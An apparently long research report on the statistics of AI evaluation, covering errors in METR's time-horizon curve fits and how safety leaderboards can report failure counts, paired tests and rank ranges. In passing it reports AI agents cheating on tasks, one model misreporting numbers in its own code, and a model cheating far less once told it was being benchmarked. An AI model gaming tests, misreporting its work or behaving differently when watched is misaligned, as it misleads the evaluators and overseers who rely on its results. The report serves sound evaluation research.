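Better prediction doesn't always make a score suitable for a leaderboard. Larger systems tend to perform better, so including system size in the item response model might improve its predictions about new tasks. But it would also lower the score of a small system that had matched a large one on every question. A buyer who wants a forecast might accept that, but it would be inappropriate for a leaderboard meant to report test performance.

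## METR's time horizons: how a regularization error lengthened the newest systems' results

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, rather than estimating any item parameters. Having few systems and many items therefore does much less harm here than in the earlier cases. But a mistake in how METR fitted its curves made some of the newest systems' scores up to 25% too high.

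*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long the system works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

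The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. Each system typically attempts each task eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. For a task that takes a human time t, the chance of success P follows

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(ln h − ln t),

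where h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope of its curve. This has the same form as the 2PL's a(θ − b), with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But the difficulty is already known, and the slope belongs to the system instead of the item. METR therefore estimates only two numbers per system, from more than a thousand attempts, and adding a system to the chart can't change the others' horizons.

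METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals h × 4^(−1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That implies a slope β of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because slopes differ between systems, a system with a longer 50% horizon than another can have a shorter 80% horizon.

### What the penalty did to the curves

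Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, explains the mistake. METR meant to choose the h and β that made the observed results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, its code instead maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β².

Subtracting β² acts like a normal prior centred on a slope of zero, where a task's length would not affect the chance of success. A log-normal prior, like those used for item discriminations, would at least have kept the slope away from zero. The corrected code keeps the penalty but makes it negligible by multiplying the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10.

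The penalty applied only to the slope, but flattening the slope also moves the horizon. As with ability in the 1PL, the best-fitting horizon for a given slope makes the weighted number of predicted successes equal the weighted number observed. If a system solves most tasks, a flatter curve predicts too many failures on short tasks. The best fit therefore has a longer horizon, which raises the predicted successes back to the observed total.

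Suppose a test has the same number of tasks at each of six lengths, and a system's true horizon is 12 hours. The table shows the system's predicted chance of success with the correct slope (0.72) and with a slope that is 10% too flat.

| Task length | Correct slope | Flatter slope, horizon still 12 h | Flatter slope, horizon refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 99.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| 4 min | 97.7% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
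| 16 min | 94.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 1 h 4 min | 85.1% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| 4 h 16 min | 67.8% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| 17 h 4 min | 43.7% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| Average | 81.2% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| 50% horizon | 12.0 h | 12.0 h | 13.8 h |

The system's horizon has grown by 15%, although its results haven't changed. For a weak system, most tasks lie beyond the horizon, so a flatter curve predicts too many successes on long tasks, and the horizon has to shrink to compensate. The next table shows the same calculation for three systems.

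| True 50% horizon | 50% horizon with flatter slope | Change in 50% horizon | Change in 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 3.7 min | −8% | −26% |
| 32 min | 32 min | none | −19% |
| 12 h | 13.8 h | +15% | −7% |

Barry reports the same pattern in the real results. The correction cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had a smaller effect on earlier systems' 50% horizons, but it changed their 80% horizons more. Claude Opus 4.6, the top system at the time, has a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Since the largest cut was 20%, its uncorrected horizon was at most about 15 hours.

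The error also exaggerated progress. In the example, the strongest system's horizon is 180 times the weakest system's, but the flatter slopes raise that ratio to 226. METR computed its published intervals by refitting the curve to resampled data, and each refit included the same penalty, so the intervals could not have revealed the problem.

### Failures on easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

A flat slope can also come from the data. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures on tasks with a 50% chance. Flattening the curve reduces this loss, so the fitted slope is flatter. The suite has few long tasks, so their results do little to prevent this.

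Barry tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved its record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.9. The change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

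Barry then tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The table shows four of the results for Opus 4.6. The approximate values are calculated from Barry's percentage changes, and the last column adjusts for errors in the human times.

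| Curve | 50% horizon | Adjusted for errors in human times |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each system | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Same, with success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each system's results on it. The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best. Pulling the slopes towards their average improved the predictions, and stronger pulls improved them more. Regularization can therefore help here if it pulls slopes towards a sensible value instead of zero.

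Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) repeated the comparison with 26 systems. The shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This favours a horizon of about 8 hours for Opus 4.6 over 12 hours, but the comparison averages over all systems, so it provides little evidence about the strongest ones in particular.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

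METR's model takes task difficulties from human times, so it doesn't have to estimate them from a few systems' answers. But if a human time is wrong, the systems' answers can't correct it. If every system fails a task listed as taking ten minutes, an ordinary item response model would give the task a high difficulty, while METR's model would still give it the difficulty of a ten-minute task.

Many of the human completion times for METR's tasks are rough. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, but 29% of tasks have only an expert's estimate. In a reply to an outside analysis, a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

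Errors of this size probably lengthen the horizons of the best systems. The tasks listed as longest are likely to have overestimated times, so a system that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it really solved. Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without errors. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. After the adjustment, the four curves in the table gave much more similar horizons.

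The choice of tasks also affects the horizons. Most of the tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones changed most systems' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning research tasks in the RE-Bench collection. On four of them, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for the earlier Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which makes both systems, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry thinks the gains are real and show how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

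Even accurate human completion times may not match how hard tasks are for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an item response model in which difficulty rises with human time along a flexible curve, and individual tasks can be harder or easier than others of the same length. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

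Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves for the strongest systems hardly changed. When they rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore works well as an ability scale, but its conversion of ability into minutes is less reliable, at least for systems in the 2-to-15-minute range.

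### Four trends that fit the same results

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also combined human times with an item response model, a Bayesian 2PL, and modelled the growth of ability over time with four curves. All four fitted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The table shows when each curve is forecast to reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years.

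| Assumed growth of the horizon | One month, average forecast | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Faster than exponential, quadratic | November 2027 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Flexible power law | January 2028 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The results can't show which forecast is right, because the curves differ mainly in their predictions for future dates. Each interval is also calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them covers the full uncertainty.

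Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, a system with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty averages less than 80% across all tasks of that length. For example, if half the tasks are three logits easier than average and half are three logits harder, the system's chances are 99% and 17%, which average 58%. At 50%, the gain on easier tasks and the loss on harder ones cancel, so the 50% horizon isn't affected.

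METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to all tasks of each length, hard and easy. Moss then accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's horizon as the one for a task of average difficulty. A Bayesian model built by the statistician who works with METR gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the tenfold error in Moss's title is not well supported. The disagreement shows that 80% horizons depend heavily on how an analyst treats differences between tasks of the same length.

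### Intervals that widened as the tasks ran out

METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. This accounts for similar tasks and for repeated attempts, which often give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that systems either passed or failed every attempt at a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

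*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom. Intervals for earlier systems usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, so the top was about four times the bottom. Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

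*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. The suite had only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. As with safety scores near 100%, so few failures provide little evidence of how far a system's ability extends beyond the test.

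Each interval describes one system, so two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap. Kwa points out that the same tasks tend to be hard for different systems, which makes comparisons between systems somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The regularization error was about that size, so it could easily have produced such a lead.

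METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." More than half of the interval for Opus 4.6 lies above that limit on the chart's logarithmic scale. A result above 16 hours can show that a system can complete nearly all the tasks in the suite, but not which of two such systems is better.

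In November 2026, METR extended the test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results on the open-ended tasks were weaker. For example, when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

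Longer tasks give the curve more data at the lengths that matter most for the best systems, but difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it does. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that month-long software projects are often easy to divide into shorter pieces. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects, and its horizon would jump without a matching jump in ability.

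### Why METR keeps the measure

Kwa defends the time horizon mainly as a way to measure the rate of progress. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so even an error of a factor of two in one system's horizon barely changes the long-run trend. For example, changing GPT-2's horizon from half a second to three seconds would make almost no difference to the slope. The measure also expresses benchmark results in a unit people understand. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for 80% horizons, but METR kept the logistic curve because it is easy to explain, there are too few tasks to estimate more parameters, and the full analysis already requires about 300,000 fits.

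An outside check, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the argument about the trend. It added the uncertainty in human times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were taken into account, because a failed attempt suggests that a task takes longer than the successful attempts show. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on a larger suite of tasks, it got a similar result, with the new horizons generally falling within the old intervals.

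This defence doesn't apply to small differences between systems. When individual horizons have large errors, a claim that one new system has overtaken another is unreliable, even though the trend over several years can still hold.

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual attempts, so outsiders could refit the curves. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) used the published task details to point out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best systems of 2025 were competing. Some questions still need data that METR has not released. Moss had only the average human time for each task and so treated the averages as exact. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

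## What a safety leaderboard should check and report

The best systems on METR's chart fail so few tasks that the upper end of a confidence interval can be more than ten times the lower end. The top systems on safety leaderboards often have few failures too, and some leaderboards show this more clearly than others.

### What three leaderboards publish

HELM Safety ranks systems by average scores, which Spagliardi and colleagues describe as the usual practice for safety benchmarks. The number of failures matters when scores are near 100%, but rounded averages can hide it. In the HELM results quoted earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00 on Anthropic Red Team. On 1,000 prompts, that could mean anywhere from zero to four unsafe replies. However, outsiders can obtain the grades for individual replies and count the failures themselves.

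MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports grades instead of decimal scores. The first version of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, had five grades from Poor to Excellent, so systems with the same grade were treated as tied. To get the top grade, a system had to give unsafe answers less than 0.1% of the time. An evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A leaderboard should report intervals for grades too, because two nearly equal systems can fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

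The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for 20 systems, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same score, so the two share a rank. Gray Swan keeps the test items private but releases results for each system and environment under an open licence.

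### Why repeated runs add less evidence than new scenarios

Gray Swan's 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Faisal reports that each variant runs five times. Repeated runs show how consistently a system behaves in one scenario but provide little evidence about how it would behave in others.

Suppose an evaluator runs 25 scenarios five times each, for 125 runs. System X cheats in all five runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. System Y cheats once in each of five scenarios. Both score 4%, and treating the 125 runs as independent gives both an interval of 1.3% to 9.1%. But X's record amounts to one bad scenario out of 25, which has an exact interval of 0.1% to 20%. If 4% of all possible scenarios made X cheat, a new set of 25 would include no such scenario 36% of the time.

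Real results can look like X's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a different benchmark. Nearly all the cheating was in two environments, and the rate was close to zero in almost all the others.

An interval can therefore show either how much the score would change if the evaluator ran the same scenarios again or how much it would change with new scenarios. A buyer usually cares about the second. To estimate it, the evaluator can resample whole scenarios, or whole environments if the scenarios within each one are alike, much as METR resamples families of tasks. The interval for Opus 5.5 is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Readers can't judge whether that is wide enough unless they know how many runs there were and what the evaluator resampled.

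A standard error can be too small even when there are millions of runs. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI systems to break their rules, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The usual formula, which treats attempts as independent, gives this rate a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, and one person's attempts are likely to resemble one another, so the uncertainty about how a new group of attackers would do is much larger.

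### Seven steps from answers to a ranking

A leaderboard could work through its results in this order:

1. Publish each system's number of failures and number of prompts, with an exact interval.
2. Compare systems prompt by prompt with a paired test, and correct for the number of pairs.
3. If the leaderboard needs an ability scale, fit the 1PL first. Add parameters only if they improve predictions of held-out answers.
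4. Refit with wider and narrower priors.
5. Check the scores on systems and items that were not in the fit.
6. Simulate systems of equal ability, refit, and compare the observed spread with the spread that chance produces.
7. Publish a range of possible ranks for each system, and mark ties.

Steps 3 to 5 have precedents in the studies discussed earlier. Lord argued for equal weights in small samples, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared fits with and without priors, and several groups tested their scores on held-out systems. Step 6 adapts the recovery check that Jiang and colleagues recommend in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Steps 1, 2 and 7 apply standard statistics. The adaptation in step 6, the order of the steps, their use on safety leaderboards and the worked examples are original to this report.

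### Counts and exact intervals

Suppose five systems answer the same 500 prompts and give 0, 1, 2, 5 and 20 unsafe answers, and no two systems fail the same prompt. An exact interval for each system contains every failure rate that is reasonably compatible with its count. Unlike the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors, it works when the count is zero.

| System | Unsafe answers | Unsafe rate, 95% exact interval | p-value against E | Possible ranks |
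|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% to 0.7% | 0.000002 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.01% to 1.1% | 0.00002 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 2 | 0.05% to 1.4% | 0.0001 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% | 0.004 | 1 to 4 |
| E | 20 | 2.5% to 6.1% | | 5 |

System A could have a nonzero failure rate despite its perfect record. If the true rate were 0.6%, A would still have a 5% chance of getting through 500 prompts without a failure, but a million similar requests would produce about 6,000 unsafe answers. The table's upper limit is slightly higher than 0.6% because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end.

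Counts also let readers check claims that are hard to judge from percentages alone. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results on how often five systems cheated in cybersecurity tests. A Chinese news article, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives some of the counts. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. Even if all the runs were independent, the p-value for the difference between 67 and 54 would be about 0.2, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

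Exact intervals account only for chance variation, and grading errors can be larger. UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. An evaluator could have people read a random sample of the answers that the judge marked safe. But if they read 500 and found no missed failures, the true share of failures among answers marked safe could still be near 0.6%, which is higher than the recorded failure rates of systems A, B and C.

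Reviewers can also be misled. When peralice checked runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first suspected false alarms, but then looked more closely and found that the grader was right, because Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code.

### Paired tests and the number of pairs

The exact paired test uses only the split items, those that one system passed and the other failed. Systems A and D have five split items, and D failed all five, so p = 0.0625, just short of significance. D and E have 25, divided 5 to 20, so p = 0.004.

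The test needs each system's result on each prompt, because totals alone don't show how many failures two systems share. If E had also failed all five prompts that D failed, the split would be 0 to 15 and p would be 0.00006. Ignoring the pairing would then understate the evidence for a difference.

Five systems form ten pairs. Testing each pair at the 5% level gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by ten. At the resulting threshold of 0.005, E still differs significantly from each of the other four, and no other pair is close to significance.

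The correction gets stricter as a leaderboard grows. The 20 systems on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark form 190 pairs, so the threshold is 0.00026. A system with no failures would then be significantly safer than another only if the other had at least 13 failures. Holm's method is less strict and controls the same error. It tests the smallest p-value against the full correction, the next smallest against a slightly weaker one, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. An evaluator can also choose a few comparisons in advance, such as each new system against its predecessor, and correct only for those.

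When runs are repeated, the evaluator should compare systems by scenario rather than by run. The evaluator takes the difference between two systems' cheating rates in each scenario and averages these differences, then repeatedly flips their signs at random and recomputes the average. If the systems are equally prone to cheating, the observed average should be typical of the recomputed ones. When one system is worse in k scenarios and the two tie in the rest, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^k. With five such scenarios, the p-value can't be lower than 0.0625, however many times the evaluator runs each one.

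This makes some of Gray Swan's differences easy to trust. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra are 62 percentage points apart, which across 25 equally weighted scenarios means Gemini did worse in at least 16. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is only 3.3 points and could come from a single scenario. Opus's interval starts at 1.2%, above Astra's score of 0.8%, but Astra's score is uncertain too. Results for individual scenarios would show whether the gap comes from one scenario or several.

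### What an ability scale does to the same five systems

Most leaderboards could stop after the paired tests. A 1PL model fitted to the five systems will rank them in the order of their totals, so it adds only the size of the gaps between them. The next table shows how those gaps depend on the normal prior for ability when every prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Gap between A and D (0 and 5 failures) | Gap between D and E (5 and 20 failures) |
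|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

D looks closer to A than to E with the narrowest prior, but closer to E with the widest. With the widest prior, the gap between A and D is the larger of the two, even though the paired test doesn't support it. A leaderboard shouldn't present a gap as a measurement if it triples when the prior changes. The gap between D and E changes much less, because both systems have enough failures to limit the prior's influence.

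If the leaderboard then tries the 2PL, it should also vary the prior on discrimination. If two systems swap ranks when the evaluator halves or doubles the width of that prior, their answers don't determine their order, and the leaderboard should report a tie.

### How far apart equal systems appear

Unlike the recovery check, the equal-ability simulation assumes that all the systems are equally safe. It shows how much of the spread on a leaderboard could be due to chance.

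An easy way to check whether chance could explain the spread in abilities is to shuffle the real answers. For each prompt, the evaluator keeps the number of unsafe answers but assigns them to systems at random. This keeps every prompt as hard as it was and removes any real difference between systems. The evaluator then refits the item response model with the same priors and settings, and records the distance between the highest and lowest abilities. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance produces a spread as wide as the observed one. The evaluator should apply the same shuffle to near-copies of a prompt, or the simulated spread will be too narrow.

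In the five-system example, the failure counts are enough to test whether the systems differ. If all five were equally safe, fewer than one shuffle in ten million would put the best and worst systems 20 failures apart. This shows that the systems are not all equally safe, but not which ones differ, so the evaluator can remove E and repeat the test. The other four systems have eight failures between them, and shuffling those puts the best and worst at least five failures apart about 9% of the time. The spread from 0 to 5 is therefore not unusual for four equally safe systems.

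The gap that chance creates between the best and worst scores grows with the number of systems. Suppose 20 systems all have a true failure rate of 0.4%, or an average of two failures in 500 prompts. In about 62% of simulations, at least one system will have no failures and another will have five or more. On a test of identical items, Warm's method would place those two at least 2.4 logits apart, so a table of abilities would show a clear best and worst system even though all 20 have the same true failure rate.

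The 2PL could give a different spread for the same answers, so the evaluator should refit the shuffled answers with the leaderboard's item response model rather than rely on a formula.

### Rank ranges and ties

A leaderboard can use the results of the paired tests to give each system a range of possible ranks, without any ability scores. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that are significantly safer. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly less safe. In the example, A, B, C and D can each rank anywhere from first to fourth, and E is fifth.

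Giving statistically tied systems a single shared rank doesn't always work. Suppose three systems have 0, 4 and 9 failures, with none in common. The first and third differ significantly (p = 0.004, against a corrected threshold of 0.017), but the middle one doesn't differ significantly from either. Their possible ranks are 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, respectively. Reporting the middle system as tied with the first would hide that it doesn't differ significantly from the third either.

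These ranges complicate a public ranking, because readers want to know which system is first and developers want to announce it. A leaderboard can still sort systems by failure count and show the ranges in the next column. If the data can't separate a group of systems, listing them alphabetically would stop readers from treating the top row as the winner.

Readers can also misread a tie as evidence that systems are equally safe. Systems A and D could have true failure rates of 0.05% and 1%, a twentyfold difference that might not show up in 500 prompts. Two Claude systems, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on the benchmark that peralice describes.

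Rare failures can matter more than the ranking. If one system gives complete instructions for a chemical weapon once in 500 answers and another never does, the difference in counts is no evidence that the first is less safe overall, but that one answer proves the first system can give such instructions. A leaderboard should therefore list and describe confirmed severe failures separately, so that a tie or an average doesn't hide them.

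Intervals also don't account for how a system responds to being tested. In one scenario where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings tentative. If they hold more widely, a system that recognises tests could rank higher on a leaderboard than its behaviour in ordinary use would justify.

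### Releasing results without releasing the test

Outsiders need a leaderboard's item-level results to run the paired tests or the shuffles. In *Position*, Jiang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should routinely release these results. They compare a benchmark that reports only a total to an exam that reports only the class average. The professional standards for educational tests ask developers who rely on a single total to show that the items together measure one thing, which a total alone can't show.

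*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) already provides a shared format for such data, with fields for standard errors and confidence intervals and an optional file that records each prompt, answer and score. Its software converts logs from HELM and two other widely used testing programs. The format also records how each evaluation was run, which can matter more than sampling error. For example, different testing software gave LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error of each score is only about 0.4 points.

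The main argument against releasing everything is that developers may train on public prompts, deliberately or not. This contamination would make later scores too high, so Gray Swan keeps its items private. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. NIST, the US standards agency, points to SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders measure how a loophole had affected the leaderboard. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest.

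A leaderboard could also publish the full response matrix with a code number in place of each prompt. Outsiders could then repeat every step of the procedure without seeing the test. The file should mark which prompts are variants of one another, because outsiders need that information to calculate correct standard errors. They could not find a wrong answer key or a judge's mistake from code numbers, so the leaderboard would still need to release the text of some prompts and answers, or let an independent reviewer read them. It could publish the remaining prompts and answers when it retires those prompts.

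### When ability scores are worth publishing

Ability scores are most useful when systems answer different prompts, as on an adaptive test or a leaderboard that replaces old prompts each year. The old and new versions of a leaderboard need enough prompts in common to put their scores on the same scale, and those shared prompts must not have leaked in the meantime.

A leaderboard can use item response models to find suspicious prompts or choose short tests without publishing ability scores. When every system has answered every prompt, failure counts with intervals are easier to understand than ability scores and depend on fewer assumptions. A leaderboard that still publishes ability scores should put the counts beside them.

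No scoring method can separate systems that pass almost every item. Jiang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether systems produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, but safety researchers were still using it after 2024.

More prompts of the same kind would help, but slowly. Suppose one system fails twice as often as another, and they never fail the same prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs about 68 prompts that one system fails and the other passes. Finding that many takes about 4,500 prompts if the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, but about 450 if the prompts are harder and the rates are 10% and 5%.

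Harder safety tests exist. No system scored above 95% on three of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed. One of the three, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk. Its results can still distinguish between systems that look almost identical on Anthropic Red Team, though only for the risks it covers.

The evaluator must also avoid choosing hard prompts in a way that favours one system. If people write attacks against system A and keep the ones that work, A will look worse than system B on the resulting test, even if the two are equally safe. Collecting equal numbers of attacks against every system on the leaderboard would reduce this bias, as would collecting attacks against systems that are not on it. The test should also keep a separate set of ordinary prompts, because resistance to skilled attackers differs from safety in everyday use.
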